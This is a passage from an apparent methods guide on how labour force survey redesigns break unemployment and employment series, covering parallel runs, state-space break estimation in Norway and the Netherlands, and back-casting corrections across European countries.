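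Some supervisors also suggested a plausible cause in focus groups. They said that interviewers on the main survey had larger caseloads and less time to follow up households that did not respond at first. Supervisors on the parallel survey also had smaller caseloads and more time to deal with problems in the field. If the extra effort reached more unemployed people, the parallel survey may have been the more accurate of the two. Other possible causes are differences between the samples and everyone involved knowing it was an experiment.

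The gap between the surveys also does not seem to come from households carrying habits over from one questionnaire to the other. Between January and May 1994, the share of households in the parallel sample that had already answered the new questionnaire fell from 88% to 50%. The gap did not shrink or change sign over those months, as it should have if earlier interviews had distorted the answers.

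Polivka and Miller also cite Tiller and Welch, who used payroll employment and unemployment insurance claims to estimate what the old survey would have shown in 1994, and put the effect of the redesign at about 0.08 points. This is good evidence that the effect was small, but the near-perfect match with Polivka and Miller's estimate is partly coincidence, because Tiller and Welch's figure includes the effect of new population weights, while Polivka and Miller use the same weights throughout to isolate the effect of the new method. The new weights alone added about 0.10 points in 1993, so the two results differ by roughly that much once the weights are treated alike.

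The weakest assumption is that the old method worked the same after the swap as before it. In the first phase, half of the parallel survey's interviewers had experience with the old questionnaire. After the swap, only 26% of its field interviewers did, and most of the others were new hires. If their inexperience raised the measured unemployment rate by 0.2 points, the estimated effect of the new method would be 0.18 points instead of 0.08, still far below the half point that BLS had announced. The 95% confidence interval for the 0.08 estimate runs from about −0.07 to 0.23, provided the assumptions hold.

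A forecaster who added the published 0.56 points to the old model's forecasts would have overestimated the unemployment rate by nearly 0.4 points, even after allowing 0.10 for the new weights. BLS later added a note to the article by Cohany and colleagues, warning that some of its initial estimates had proved inaccurate.

### Larger breaks in the detailed figures

The redesign had a small effect on the overall unemployment rate but a large effect on many other series. Polivka and Miller estimate these effects with the same model and report each one both as an amount to add and as a factor to multiply by. The table shows the amounts to add.

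| Series | 1993 average (%) | Effect of new method (points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate, ages 25–54 | 5.8 | −0.08 | 0.08 |
| Unemployment rate, ages 55–64 | 4.7 | +0.50 | 0.21 |
| Unemployment rate, 65 and over | 3.2 | +1.52 | 0.31 |
| Employment rate, women | 54.1 | +0.84 | 0.13 |
| Employment rate, men | 69.9 | −0.25 | 0.14 |
| Re-entrants, share of the unemployed | 24.6 | +7.79 | 0.47 |
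| New entrants, share of the unemployed | 10.0 | −4.01 | 0.30 |
| Part-time workers, share of the employed | 17.5 | +1.73 | 0.13 |
| Part-time for economic reasons, share of the employed | 5.3 | −1.00 | 0.06 |

The unemployment rate for people aged 65 and over rose by about half. Retired people had often complained that the old interview was tedious. In the new one, anyone aged 50 or over who says they are retired goes straight to a question about whether they want a job, "either full or part time". Those who say yes are then asked about their job search, which probably prompts some people to mention a search they would not have reported before. People aged 65 and over made up less than 3% of the labour force, so the change added only about 0.04 percentage points to the overall rate, but it will add more as the population ages.

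Re-entrants are unemployed people who have worked before but were outside the labour force just before they began looking. The old questionnaire asked unemployed people whether they had started looking because they lost or quit a job, and many probably named their last job even if they had left it years earlier. The new one asks what they were doing just before they began looking. The definition also changed, so that someone who had only ever worked part-time used to count as a new entrant and now counts as a re-entrant.

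The higher employment rate for women means about 750,000 more women in work. The rate for men fell, so a forecaster who checked only the total would have seen a rise of just 0.33 points. The number of people working part-time for economic reasons dropped because interviewers now ask whether such workers want full-time work and are available for it. The old survey inferred this from their reasons for working part-time. The redesign also changed how the survey records the duration of unemployment, which caused the break in flow rates described earlier.

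Some effects appeared only when researchers compared households by how many times they had taken part. In *The evolution of rotation group bias*, Krueger, Mas and Niu find that the differences in unemployment rates between earlier and later interviews jumped after the 1994 redesign. Nonresponse also increased, and they consider it a likely cause of the growing bias. The average could therefore change little even if the rate rose in some interview groups and fell in others.

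### Testing in both directions

With only the 1993 data, nobody could have separated the effect of the new method (N) from the effect of the parallel survey (P). Every household in the small sample got the new questionnaire and every household in the main sample got the old one, so each month's gap between the two contained N + P. Eighteen months of data made the estimate of that sum more precise but didn't help separate the two effects, and a sample ten times larger wouldn't have helped either.

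Swapping the methods reverses the sign of N while P stays the same. The swap does not have to involve the same households. When Statistics Netherlands redesigned its travel survey in 1998, it randomly divided each month's sample of 14,650 addresses between the old and new methods. According to the 2008 paper by van den Brakel and colleagues, 13,000 addresses a month got the old method and 1,650 the new one in the first half of the year. The office then gradually reversed the proportions. If field staff tend to give a small experimental group more attention, this would affect the new method's results in spring and the old method's at the end of the year, so the gap between them would change.

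An office that cannot afford a swap could give some households in its parallel survey the old questionnaire from the start. The same staff would handle both methods, and comparing the old-method households in the main and parallel surveys would measure the parallel-survey effect directly. BLS has proposed a run of 45,000 households a month for its online questionnaire, where treating both groups equally in the field matters at least as much as sample size.

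The Dutch labour force redesign of 2021 avoided some of the American problems. It changed the questionnaire and the fieldwork and replaced a sample of households with a sample of individuals. Van den Brakel and Das planned to run both designs at full sample size for three months from October 2020, so that neither would be a small survey with lighter caseloads. Dutch respondents give five interviews, but the budget covered a parallel run of only the first, so a time-series model had to estimate the breaks in the other four.

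The pandemic kept interviewers from visiting homes in the first half of 2021, and a sudden turn in the labour market might have coincided with the switch to the new design. Statistics Netherlands' *Methodological summary* gives this risk as the reason for continuing the old design until June, which extended the parallel run to nine months.

*Monthly Labour Force Figures during the 2021 Redesign* (van den Brakel, 2022) estimates that the new design added 108,000 unemployed people (standard error 15,000) to a total of about 300,000. It also added 165,000 employed people (standard error 33,000), nearly all of them under 25. Together these changes raised the unemployment rate by about one percentage point.

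Monthly estimates of the break in unemployment ranged from 52,000 to 189,000, about as much variation as sampling error alone would produce. The average for the three months originally planned was 92,000, so the extension changed the estimate only moderately, but it made it much more precise. Because the two designs never swapped samples or field staff, the Dutch figures may include a parallel-survey effect. But that effect would have to be very large to explain a rise of a third in the number of unemployed people, and there is less reason to expect one when both surveys run at full size.

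## Estimating the break from the time series

When a parallel run is small or absent, statisticians can estimate the level shift by modelling the series itself. They project what the old survey would have shown after the switch and compare the projection with the new figures. They usually use a state-space model, which splits the series into unobserved parts, such as trend, seasonality and the level shift, and updates its estimates of them with each observation. A small parallel run can provide a starting estimate of the shift.

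### Building the model

Norway's labour force survey interviews each person eight times, at three-month intervals. People at their first interview form wave 1, those at their second form wave 2, and so on, so the survey yields eight separate monthly estimates of, say, the number of unemployed people. Hungnes, Skjerpen and colleagues (2022), in *Structural break in the Norwegian LFS due to the 2021 redesign*, model the eight together. With slightly different notation, their equation for wave j in month t is

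yⱼₜ = Tₜ + Mₜ + Iₜ + λⱼₜ + eⱼₜ + δⱼSₜ

1. Tₜ is the trend. It changes each month by a slope Rₜ, and the slope changes by a small random amount wₜ, so that Tₜ = Tₜ₋₁ + Rₜ₋₁ and Rₜ = Rₜ₋₁ + wₜ. This trend can bend but cannot jump.
2. Mₜ is the seasonal effect, which can change slowly over the years, and Iₜ is whatever is peculiar to a single month. All eight waves share these two parts and the trend, because they describe the same labour market.
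3. λⱼₜ is the wave effect, which captures rotation bias. Until 2019, wave 1 gave an average of 112,000 unemployed people, compared with 97,000 for the whole sample.
4. eⱼₜ is the sampling error. A wave that happens to contain too many employed people will probably still contain too many three months later, because the same people answer again. For women aged 25–74, about 77% of the error in the employment estimate carries over to the next interview. For unemployment among younger women it is only 8%. A model that ignored this would mistake a run of similar errors for a change in the trend.
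5. δⱼSₜ is the break. The step indicator Sₜ is 0 until December 2020 and 1 from January 2021, and δⱼ is the level shift in wave j.

The data can't determine the level of the eight wave effects, because raising them all by 1,000 and lowering the trend by 1,000 would fit equally well. The model therefore needs one more rule. Hungnes and colleagues make the effects sum to zero, so the break in the published figures is the average of the eight δs. Statistics Netherlands instead assumes that first interviews are unbiased, so the break in its figures is the δ of wave 1.

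### How the Kalman filter estimates the break

The Kalman filter works through the data one month at a time. It predicts the next figure from the current estimates of all the parts, compares the prediction with the actual figure, and divides the difference among the parts, giving more to those that are more uncertain. The data from before the redesign contain no information about δ, so its uncertainty is unlimited and the filter assigns it the entire difference in the first month of the new survey.

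Suppose a survey has only one wave. The projection for the first month of the new survey is 100,000 unemployed people, with a standard error of 4,000. The new survey gives 112,000, with a standard error of 3,000. The estimated break is 12,000, with a standard error of √(4,000² + 3,000²), or 5,000.

A control series improves the projection. If the number of registered jobseekers rose unexpectedly that month, and the register and the survey normally move together, the filter raises the projection for the survey too, perhaps to 106,000 with a standard error of 2,000. The estimated break falls to 6,000 and its standard error to 3,600, with half of the apparent break now attributed to a real rise in unemployment.

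A small parallel run can improve the estimate further. If the run gives an estimate of 9,000 with a standard error of 5,000, the filter combines the two estimates, weighting each by the inverse of its squared standard error. The result is about 7,000 with a standard error of 2,900, which is more precise than either estimate alone.

The filter revises its estimate of δ as new months of data show where the trend was heading when the survey changed. A second calculation, called smoothing, then runs backwards from the latest month so that every estimate draws on the whole series. The filter also requires an estimate of how much each part normally varies. Statisticians choose the variances that make the observed prediction errors most probable.

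### The assumption about real change

The method assumes that the rest of the model captures any real change at the date of the break. A well-conducted parallel run estimates the break directly, so it doesn't need this assumption, as van den Brakel and Krieg point out in *Dealing with small sample sizes, rotation group bias and discontinuities* (2015). In the invented example, the model without the register attributed 6,000 newly unemployed people to the new questionnaire. If unemployment stays higher, further months of data will not correct the mistake.

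A trend that cannot jump is also a stronger assumption than the autoregression used earlier, in which data from long after the break added little. With a smooth trend, those later months help much more and reduce the standard error of the break, but this extra precision is only as reliable as the assumption that the trend is smooth.

### Norway's redesign of 2021

Hungnes and colleagues use monthly data from January 2006 to October 2021. Only ten of these 190 months come from the new survey. They fit separate models for employment and unemployment among men and women aged 15–24 and 25–74, and add up the results.

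The redesign followed the European rules of 2021, and Statistics Norway also began to sample individuals instead of families and stopped letting relatives answer for each other. All eight waves switched to the new questionnaire in January 2021. No part of the survey still measured the labour market in the old way, so the researchers needed register data to track how the economy was changing.

The register of employees served as the control for employment. From January 2020, its 12-month changes had a correlation of 0.93 with those in the survey. For unemployment, the number of jobseekers registered with the welfare administration was initially a poor control, with a correlation of only 0.29. The register counted temporarily laid-off workers as unemployed immediately, whereas the survey treated them as employed for the first 90 days. Removing these short layoffs from the register raised the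 correlation to 0.72. The register also counts jobseekers at the end of the month, while the survey covers the whole month. Averaging the register's counts at the start and end of each month raised the correlation to 0.80.

Among young people, the adjusted register still had correlations of only 0.23 for men and 0.12 for women. But the fitted models put the correlation between the survey and register slopes close to 1 in every group. The two results can differ because the models separate the trend from sampling noise, which is large for young unemployed people. That noise also means the data provide only a weak check on whether the two trends move together in these groups.

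| Group | Break in employment | Standard error | Break in unemployment | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men 15–24 | −1,608 | 2,252 | +3,275 | 1,670 |
| Men 25–74 | −381 | 4,025 | −1,552 | 2,346 |
| Women 15–24 | +8,115 | 2,145 | +4,940 | 1,442 |
| Women 25–74 | +15,738 | 3,709 | −1,292 | 1,736 |
| Total | +21,864 | 6,295 | +5,371 | 3,659 |

The redesign raised measured employment by about 22,000, or a little over half a percent of the population aged 15–74. Women account for the whole increase, while the estimate for men is slightly negative and not significant. Among young people, one reason for this difference may be that the new survey leaves out conscripts, whom the old one counted as employed. The model estimates only the total effect of the redesign, which isn't enough to confirm this explanation.

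The total break in unemployment is not significant, but it combines a clear rise of 8,215 among people under 25 with a small, non-significant fall among older people. Based on the average numbers of employed and unemployed people since January 2020, the estimated breaks raise the overall unemployment rate by only about 0.14 percentage points. The youth rate rises by about 1.6 points, from a little over 12% to about 14%, while the rate for older people falls by 0.13 points. Forecasters of youth unemployment therefore need to account for the redesign, even though it barely changes the overall rate.

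Only the average across waves is precise enough to be useful. For young men's employment, the estimates for individual waves range from −10,378 in wave 6 to +13,227 in wave 2, each with a standard error of more than 6,000.

### The influence of the small parallel survey

In the last quarter of 2020, Statistics Norway used the new questionnaire to interview an extra sample of about 2,600 people, mainly to train its interviewers. *Break estimation in the Norwegian LFS due to the 2021 redesign* (Hamre, Hungnes and colleagues, 2022) compares the results with those from wave 1 of the regular survey. The new questionnaire put the number of employed people 100,000 higher (standard error 37,000) and the number of unemployed people 12,000 lower (standard error 23,000).

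The researchers gave the model these results as prior information, separately for each group. Since people in the extra sample were interviewed only once, the information applies only to wave 1. The filter starts from the parallel survey's estimate and standard error for that wave, and with unlimited uncertainty for the other seven.

The prior information changed the employment result considerably. A model without it, using data up to August 2021, estimated the break at 8,506 with a standard error of 6,999, which is not significant. With the prior, the estimate was 27,710 using data up to September and 21,864, the final figure, using data up to October. The extra months and some retuning of the model explain part of the difference, but wave 1 alone, one of eight waves, accounts for almost three-quarters of the gap between 8,506 and 21,864.

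The two sources also disagree about wave 1 itself.

| Break in employment, wave 1 | Parallel survey | Model without it | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men 25–74 | +30,663 | −47,205 | −13,846 |
| Women 25–74 | +47,087 | −32,835 | +10,314 |

In both groups, the estimates from the parallel survey and from the model without it differ by almost 80,000. If the two estimates were independent, the difference would be about three standard errors, which is unlikely to be due to chance. Averaging them reduces the standard error but doesn't explain the conflict. The parallel survey may have had an effect of its own, especially since its interviewers were still learning the questionnaire. The American parallel survey probably had such an effect in 1993. Alternatively, the model may not have separated the effect of the pandemic from that of the redesign. In either case, the total of 22,000 is less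 certain than its standard error suggests.

### Separating the redesign from the pandemic

The redesign took effect while the pandemic was still disrupting the Norwegian labour market. A trend flexible enough for 2006 to 2019 is much too stiff for the spring of 2020, so the estimated break may include part of the real change in the labour market.

Hungnes and colleagues therefore let the slope of the trend vary more from January 2020, in both the survey and the register. They multiply the variance of the slope's monthly changes by one factor for the first half of 2020 and by a smaller one from July 2020. The best-fitting factors are between 16 and 49 for the first period. For the second, they are between about 3 and 13 for employment and about 1 and 5 for unemployment.

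Without this adjustment, the estimated break in employment would have been 24,307 instead of 21,864. The paper's Norwegian-language summary gives the break as just over 24,000, which matches the unadjusted model, while Statistics Norway's summary uses about 22,000. The adjustment changes the estimates for some groups by more than it changes the total. Without it, the estimate would have been +5,002 instead of −381 for men aged 25–74, and 5,442 instead of 8,115 for young women.

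A researcher who ignored the pandemic would have reported a total break in unemployment of 7,841, with a standard error of 3,440. That estimate is significant at the 5% level, but the better model, which adjusts for the pandemic, gives 5,371, which is not.

Statistical tests clearly reject a constant variance in all eight models. The size of the adjustment is less certain. The final search covered only three factors for early 2020 (16, 25 and 49), and the selected factor was 16 or 49 in five of the eight models, so a factor outside this range might have fitted better. The published standard errors were calculated as if the selected factors were known, which makes them somewhat too small.

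Part of the break in unemployment was probably temporary. Before 2021, the survey automatically counted people as unemployed once they had been fully laid off for more than 90 days. Since then, it has counted them as unemployed only if they say they are looking for work and available for it, and otherwise as outside the labour force. This change lowers measured unemployment most when long layoffs are common, as they were in early 2021, but the model estimates a single constant shift for the ten months to October. In a normal year with few layoffs, the redesign would probably raise unemployment by more than 5,371.

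### Three Dutch redesigns in one model

Statistics Netherlands has produced its monthly labour force figures with a state-space model since 2010, and has added a new set of step variables to the model for each of three survey redesigns. The survey has five waves, three months apart.

| Year | Main change | Parallel run |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Telephone replaces many face-to-face first interviews | Wave 1, six months |
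| 2012 | Households are first asked to answer online | Waves 1 and 2, six months |
| 2021 | Sample of individuals instead of households | Wave 1, nine months |

For each redesign, the model estimates the breaks in the waves that had no parallel run. The 2010 redesign raised the number of unemployed people by about 50,000, and the 2012 redesign added a little more. Both effects are smaller than the 108,000 measured in the 2021 parallel run.

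The Norwegian model treats the result of its parallel survey as uncertain, whereas van den Brakel enters the Dutch results as known values. During a parallel run, the Dutch model uses each month's gap between the two surveys, and afterwards it uses the average gap. Van den Brakel and Krieg compared six ways of handling the 2010 break and found that this method gave the smoothest transition. The method ignores the parallel run's sampling error. This does limited harm when the break is much larger than that error, as it was in 2021. In Norway, the same method would have fixed the employment break in wave 1 at 100,000, despite a standard error of 37,000.

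The Netherlands also introduced its new design more gradually than Norway did. It switched wave 1 in January 2021, wave 2 in April and one more wave each quarter until January 2022. In the meantime, the remaining waves still used the old design, an advantage that Norway gave up by switching all its waves at once.

Even so, the first estimates for each wave were unstable. The estimated break in unemployment for wave 2 changed substantially as new monthly data were added after April, and settled at around 100,000 by December. This is close to the wave 1 result but doesn't independently confirm it, because the model uses the wave 1 figure to set the level of the trend.

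Each redesign also makes the estimated trend less certain. The trend's standard error rises whenever another wave switches to the new design, then falls slowly as data from that design accumulate. After the 2012 redesign, it kept falling for seven years. Van den Brakel and Krieg therefore advise statistical offices to redesign their surveys as rarely as possible.

Australia's statistics office combined the same kind of model with a much larger experiment. *Using state space models as a statistical impact measurement of survey redesigns* (2019) describes how the office ran the old and new labour force surveys side by side, then kept improving its estimate of the break while introducing the new design. More recently, Dutch statisticians extended the approach to a consumer confidence survey that changed in 2017. Their algorithm first constructs uninterrupted input series for the model, which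 allowed them to publish consistent figures back to 1986.

### Phasing in a new design without a parallel run

Some offices can't run the old and new surveys in parallel. In 2017 and 2018, Britain's Office for National Statistics replaced paper questionnaires with tablets in its International Passenger Survey of travellers at ports and airports. It had to train the interviewers one team at a time, so it introduced the tablets site by site. Smith describes how the office estimated the breaks without parallel data.

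Like Norway's, the model has a trend and a seasonal part, but it replaces the step indicator with the share of the estimate that comes from the new method. For visits to Britain by overseas residents, this share was 3% in September 2017, 41% in December, 76% in March 2018 and 100% in April.

Before the change, the statisticians tested the method by adding artificial breaks to old data. Forecasters can do the same with any series. In two of these tests, the break added to overseas visits was 283,000, but the phase-in began at different dates.

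| Time of estimate | First test | Second test |
|---|---|---|
| End of the phase-in | 141,000 | 478,000 |
| Four months later | 314,000 | 291,000 |
| Ten months later | 302,000 | 276,000 |

At the end of the phase-in, one estimate was half the true break and the other was 1.7 times the true break. Four months later, both were within about 11% of it. Waiting doesn't always improve the estimate, though. In a test on the total number of arriving passengers, the estimate settled too low, and the true break ended up at the edge of the 95% confidence interval or outside it.

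The estimated break depended heavily on the choice of trend. In one simulation with a true break of 283,000, a smooth trend gave an estimate of 295,000, with a standard error of 66,000. A trend whose level receives a random shock every month gave 444,000, with a standard error of 144,000. The smooth trend came closer in nine of the ten series, even though a standard unit-root test favoured the other trend. This supports the smooth trend for these passenger series, but the result might differ for a labour market that can change suddenly.

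When the tablets were introduced, uncertainty before Brexit was affecting travel and migration. Twenty months after the phase-in ended, only one of the ten series had a significant break. Visits by overseas residents appeared to have dropped by 234,000 a month because of the tablets, with a standard error of 54,000.

The office had already decided not to adjust any series. One reason was that testing ten series makes a false alarm more likely. This reason is weak in the case of overseas visits, because the final estimate is 4.3 standard errors from zero, and even a strict correction for ten tests requires only 2.8. The other reason was that the estimate might include real changes in travel before Brexit. This reason is much stronger, because the model had no parallel run or control series to separate those changes from the effect of the tablets.

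## Rebuilding a comparable series for earlier years

An estimate of the level shift describes only the months around the switch, but a forecasting model needs years of comparable data. Back-casting provides this data by recalculating the earlier figures under the new measure. The statistical office can reclassify each person in the old interviews under the new rule. Alternatively, the office or a forecaster can adjust the published totals.

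### Recoding individual records

Recoding works only if the old survey collected all the information the new rule uses. Weekly hours are enough to apply a new hours threshold, but a three-month limit on absences from work also requires a record of how long each absence is expected to last. The survey must also have covered the relevant questions with everyone the new rule could reclassify. If it skipped the job-search questions for people with jobs, and the new rule removes some of them from employment, their records don't show whether they are unemployed or outside the labour force.

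Records collected under Romania's old rule for farmers could lack the detail needed to apply the new one. According to INSSE, the country's statistical office, farmers who owned their produce counted as employed if they intended to sell or barter even part of it. Since 2021, they have counted only if they produce mainly for sale or barter. A record marked "partly for sale" could describe a farmer who sells nearly everything or one who sells a single sack. The office therefore adapted its 2018–2020 questionnaires so that it could classify farmers under both rules, as *Methodological summary on back calculation of LFS series* describes.

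Italy also added questions in January 2018, three years before the new rule took effect, which gave Istat 36 months of interviews that it could classify under both the old and new rules. Portugal needed no extra questions for its two most important changes, the exclusion of own-use farming and the new age limits, so it recoded its records back to 2009. To check the rest of the redesign, it gave the old questionnaire to a small extra sample in early 2021. Statistics Portugal's *Portuguese Labour Force Survey* reports no significant further effect, although a small sample over one quarter could easily miss a moderate one.

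Recoded figures add up across subgroups, and the correction can differ from month to month. But recoding can't correct for a change in how interviewers ask questions. If they never read out a list of casual jobs, the old records don't show who would have said yes to one.

### Adding or multiplying

When recoding is impossible, the simplest adjustment adds the level shift δ, measured at the link date T, to every earlier figure:

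newₜ = oldₜ + δ

The alternative multiplies every earlier figure by the ratio of the two measures at the link date:

newₜ = oldₜ × (new_T / old_T)

Suppose the old measure is 6% at the link date T and the new one is 5%. The difference δ is then −1 percentage point, and the ratio of new to old is 5/6. Van den Brakel and colleagues also propose a formula for fractions, which must stay between 0 and 1. It multiplies δ by oldₜ(1 − oldₜ) / [old_T(1 − old_T)], so the correction shrinks towards zero as oldₜ approaches 0 or 1.

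| Old rate (%) | Additive (%) | Multiplicative (%) | Formula for fractions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 11 | 10 | 10.1 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The choice between additive and multiplicative adjustment changes the size of past cycles. When the old rate rises from 3% in a boom to 12% in a recession, the additive series also rises by 9 points, from 2% to 11%, but the multiplicative series rises by only 7.5, from 2.5% to 10%. The multiplicative series quadruples, as the old rate does, while the additive series rises to five and a half times its starting value. A forecaster who uses the multiplicative series will estimate that unemployment responds a sixth less to the same fall in output than one who uses the additive series.

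Adding a constant to the old series is right if the reclassified people are a constant share of the labour force, and multiplying it by a constant is right if they are a constant share of the unemployed. A single link date can't show which is true. If the old measure is 6% and the new one 5% at the link date, and the old measure rises to 8% during a parallel run, the new one should be 7% in the first case and 6.7% in the second. That difference of a third of a point is about the smallest that a full year of the American parallel run could reliably detect.

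### Carrying a correction into distant years

Either formula applies the gap measured in one period to all the others. In Italy, the new rule excluded far more people from the employment count during the pandemic than before it, so a correction measured in 2020 would have been almost nine times too large for 2019.

A correction measured in one year may not suit earlier decades, because the size of the affected group can change greatly. Spain raised its employment figure for 2000 by 7.55%, mostly because an improved labour force survey found more part-time workers. The Spanish statistical office left the 1995 figure unchanged and phased in the increase over the next five years. This made output per worker appear to fall over that period, although the previous series had shown a modest rise. *A Mixed Splicing Procedure for Economic Time Series* (de la Fuente, 2009) shows that carrying the same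 percentage back to every year also causes problems. When applied to the 1995 gap between two employment series, this method raises the 1955 figure by 13%. About half of that gap exists because the newer series counts jobs instead of workers, yet only 0.55% of active workers reported a second occupation in the 1950 census.

His compromise assumes that a share θ of the proportional gap already existed at the start of the old series and that the gap then grew at a steady rate. If d is the gap at the link date and the old series is T years long, the correction in year t is

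d × θ^((T − t)/T)

For 1995–2000 he sets θ at 0.9, because part-time work was already common in 1995. He acknowledges that this is a judgement, but the two standard methods also involve one, because they implicitly set θ at 0 or 1.

Where the data allow it, correcting only the affected group is better. Romania calculated the share of farm workers who stayed employed under the new rule, averaged it for each quarter of the year, and applied it to the number of farm workers in every year back to 2009. Suppose 60% of farm workers lose employed status, and their number fell from two million in an early year to one million in a late one. The correction then removes 1.2 million people from employment in the early year and 600,000 in the late one. The method still assumes that the share losing employed status was the same from year to year.

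### The European corrections after 2021

The European regulation that took effect in January 2021 required countries to send Eurostat either rebuilt series or correction factors by the end of that year. These had to cover 14 series on employment and unemployment by sex and broad age group, from the first quarter of 2009 to the last quarter of 2020. Countries could send up to eight factors, two per quarter, and Eurostat applied the same factors to all twelve years. Of the 31 countries listed, 19 sent complete series, the Netherlands and Slovakia sent factors, and ten reported no break.

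| Country and group | Method | Employment | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2018–19 average | Constant factors | −560,000 (−1.33%) | −100,000 (−6.91%) |
| Sweden, 2021 population | Amounts scaled to population | −69,000 | +2,000 |
| Italy, 2020 | Recoded records | −238,000 | +13,000 |
| Finland, men 25–64, early 2009 | New weights | −16,500 (−1.5%) | +1,600 (+2.0%) |

The German figures come from Destatis' *Explanations on the calculation of break-free time series for selected main indicators* (2021). Unemployment in the survey was 10.5% higher in the first three quarters of 2021 than in 2018–2019, while registered unemployment was 17.4% higher. Destatis attributes the whole 6.9-point difference to the redesign. This assumes that the two measures would otherwise have risen by the same percentage during the pandemic, which is doubtful because people can register as unemployed without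 meeting the survey's search test. Together, the two German corrections lower the unemployment rate for 2018–2019 from 3.3% to 3.1%. Because the factor is constant, it would remove 200,000 people in a year with twice as many unemployed.

*Methodological summary on the break corrections for the FI-LFS* (2021) reports that the gap between old and new estimates for Finland widened between 2009 and 2020 for several indicators, because nonresponse grew and became more uneven. A constant correction would have missed this widening.

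Italy recoded its records for 2018–2020 and used regressions for 2004–2017. Istat's *Italian Time Series Back Recalculation* describes 30 regressions, one for each combination of sex, age group and labour force status. They predict the new figure from the old one, its seasonal pattern and, where relevant, the number of people affected by the rules on lay-offs and leave. All 30 have an R² above 0.9999, but this is weak evidence that they estimate the gap between the old and new series well. The two series are nearly identical in level, so even a poor estimate of the gap would give an R² close to 1.

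Rebuilding also moves the break instead of removing it. In Eurostat's monthly unemployment data, the series for Germany, Poland and nine other countries now break in January 2009, where the rebuilt part begins. That was in the middle of a recession, when a forecaster can hardly separate a change in measurement from a real change in unemployment. Eurostat also overwrote the old monthly figures and supplies them only on request. It has not corrected its detailed quarterly and annual tables, so the same group can have two different figures for 2019.

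### Sweden's new weights

Sweden began by adjusting totals. In 2021 it gave 80% of its sample the new questionnaire and 20% the old one. For employed women aged 25–64, this parallel run put the effect of the questionnaire at −2,500, with a margin of ±44,600. Önskog and Videll (2021), in *Methodological summary of corrections to the main indicator series*, therefore used a direct count of the women who lost employed status under the new definition, which gave −16,800 with a margin of ±4,500. Adding new register data to the survey's weights lowered the estimate by another 14,900. The ±4,500 margin is valid only if the rest of the questionnaire had no effect. The parallel run is consistent with that assumption, but its margin is so wide that it is also consistent with an effect of +40,000.

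Statistics Sweden later rebuilt the individual records for 2005–2020, so that users could produce any table they wanted. The method, which Önskog and Videll describe in *Correcting for time series breaks in the Swedish Labour Force Survey*, has three steps:

1. Adjust more than 1,200 published series, using the estimated breaks.
2. Change the status of some people in the old records. A model picks out those whom the new survey would probably have classified differently, based on details such as the reason for an absence and its length.
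3. Recalculate every respondent's weight so that the totals match 159 of the adjusted series and 25 regional populations.

The second step is necessary because weighting can't produce a positive estimate for a subgroup with no respondents. The new questionnaire identifies many more people who are available for work but not looking for it, and in some months the old sample contained nobody in a particular subgroup of them.

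The number of constraints in the third step is a compromise, because adding more keeps the other series closer to their adjusted values but too many make the weights erratic or even negative. In the final version, the new weight was between 50% and 100% of the old weight in all but 704 of more than three million interviews. A few series, including overtime, still have a break in January 2021, and Statistics Sweden marks them as unreliable.

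Corrections for distant years remain uncertain. For 2005–2015, an improved model estimated that the new definition affected about 10,000 fewer people than the previous method had estimated. That difference is about a quarter of the 39,000 by which the new definition lowered employment in 2021.

### Switzerland's prediction test

Switzerland tested for a break with a model that estimates the probability that someone is unemployed from their personal characteristics and from pension insurance and job placement records. *Correcting breaks in time series in Eurostat's main indicator series* reports that statisticians fitted the model to interviews from 2015–2020, applied it to 2021, and compared the predicted total with the survey's. The confidence intervals broadly overlapped, so they made no correction.

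This is weak evidence that there was no break. Given one unemployed person and one other person, the model assigns the unemployed one the higher probability of unemployment 82.4% of the time, but ranking individuals well doesn't guarantee an accurate total. The prediction's margin of ±4,800, on roughly 270,000 unemployed people, excludes any bias and the survey's own sampling error. Two 95% intervals can also overlap when the difference between the estimates is statistically significant. The Swiss statisticians say the method detects only large breaks. Forecasters should therefore treat the Swiss shift as small and uncertain rather than as zero.

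### Making subgroups add up

After multiplicative corrections, subgroups usually no longer add up to their total. Suppose that at the link date the new measure lowers the number of unemployed men from 100 to 90 and of unemployed women from 100 to 70. The total falls from 200 to 160, a factor of 0.8. In an earlier year with 200 unemployed men and 100 unemployed women, the separate factors of 0.9 and 0.7 give 180 men and 70 women, or 250 together, but the factor for the total gives 240.

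Adding up the groups and ignoring the separate total is easy, but it discards what is often the most precise estimate. Van den Brakel and colleagues instead spread the discrepancy over all the figures in proportion to their variances. If the errors are independent, with standard errors of 8 for men and 4 each for women and the total, the men's figure falls by 6.7 to 173.3, the women's falls by 1.7 to 68.3, and the total rises by 1.7 to 241.7. The groups then add up to the total, apart from rounding. Additive corrections avoid the problem if the shifts for the groups sum to the shift for the total. In either case, it is safer to rebuild the numbers of people and calculate the rates from them, because subgroup rates don't add up to the overall rate.

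A simple check is that the percentage correction for a total must lie between the corrections for its parts. The German table fails this check for unemployment at ages 25–64, where the correction is −9.75% for women and −9.55% for men, but −6.06% for both together. The survey's increase for the combined group also lies outside the increases for men and women, which is arithmetically impossible, so the error is probably in the table rather than the method.

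Where a country sent no figures for a smaller age group, Eurostat applied the group's share in the old data to the corrected total for the larger group. This assumes that the redesign affected everyone in the larger group equally.

### Seasonal adjustment and uncertainty

A forecaster should link the unadjusted figures first and then seasonally adjust the whole series. Otherwise the software may treat part of the jump as a seasonal effect. If the break varies by season, the correction must too. Sweden's new definition lowered measured employment among women aged 25–64 by 8,000 in summer and 20,500 in the rest of the year. Subtracting the average of 16,800 throughout would make every rebuilt summer figure 8,800 too low and the figures for other months 3,700 too high. Estimating such a pattern takes at least a year of overlap, according to Istat. Önskog and Videll also used seasonal adjustment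 software to check the finished series for a remaining jump in January 2021, a useful check for large errors.

The rebuilt figures are less certain than the originals because the correction is itself an estimate. For the additive method, with independent samples,

variance of rebuilt figure = variance of old figure + variance of δ

If the standard errors are 0.2 points for the old figure and 0.15 for δ, the rebuilt figure has a standard error of 0.25. Averaging many months reduces the sampling error but not the error in δ, which shifts every month of the rebuilt series by the same amount. With a multiplicative correction, this shared error grows with the unemployment rate. If the ratio of 5/6 has a standard error of 0.025, the resulting standard error in the rebuilt rate is 0.3 points when the old rate is 12% but only 0.075 when it is 3%, before counting sampling error.

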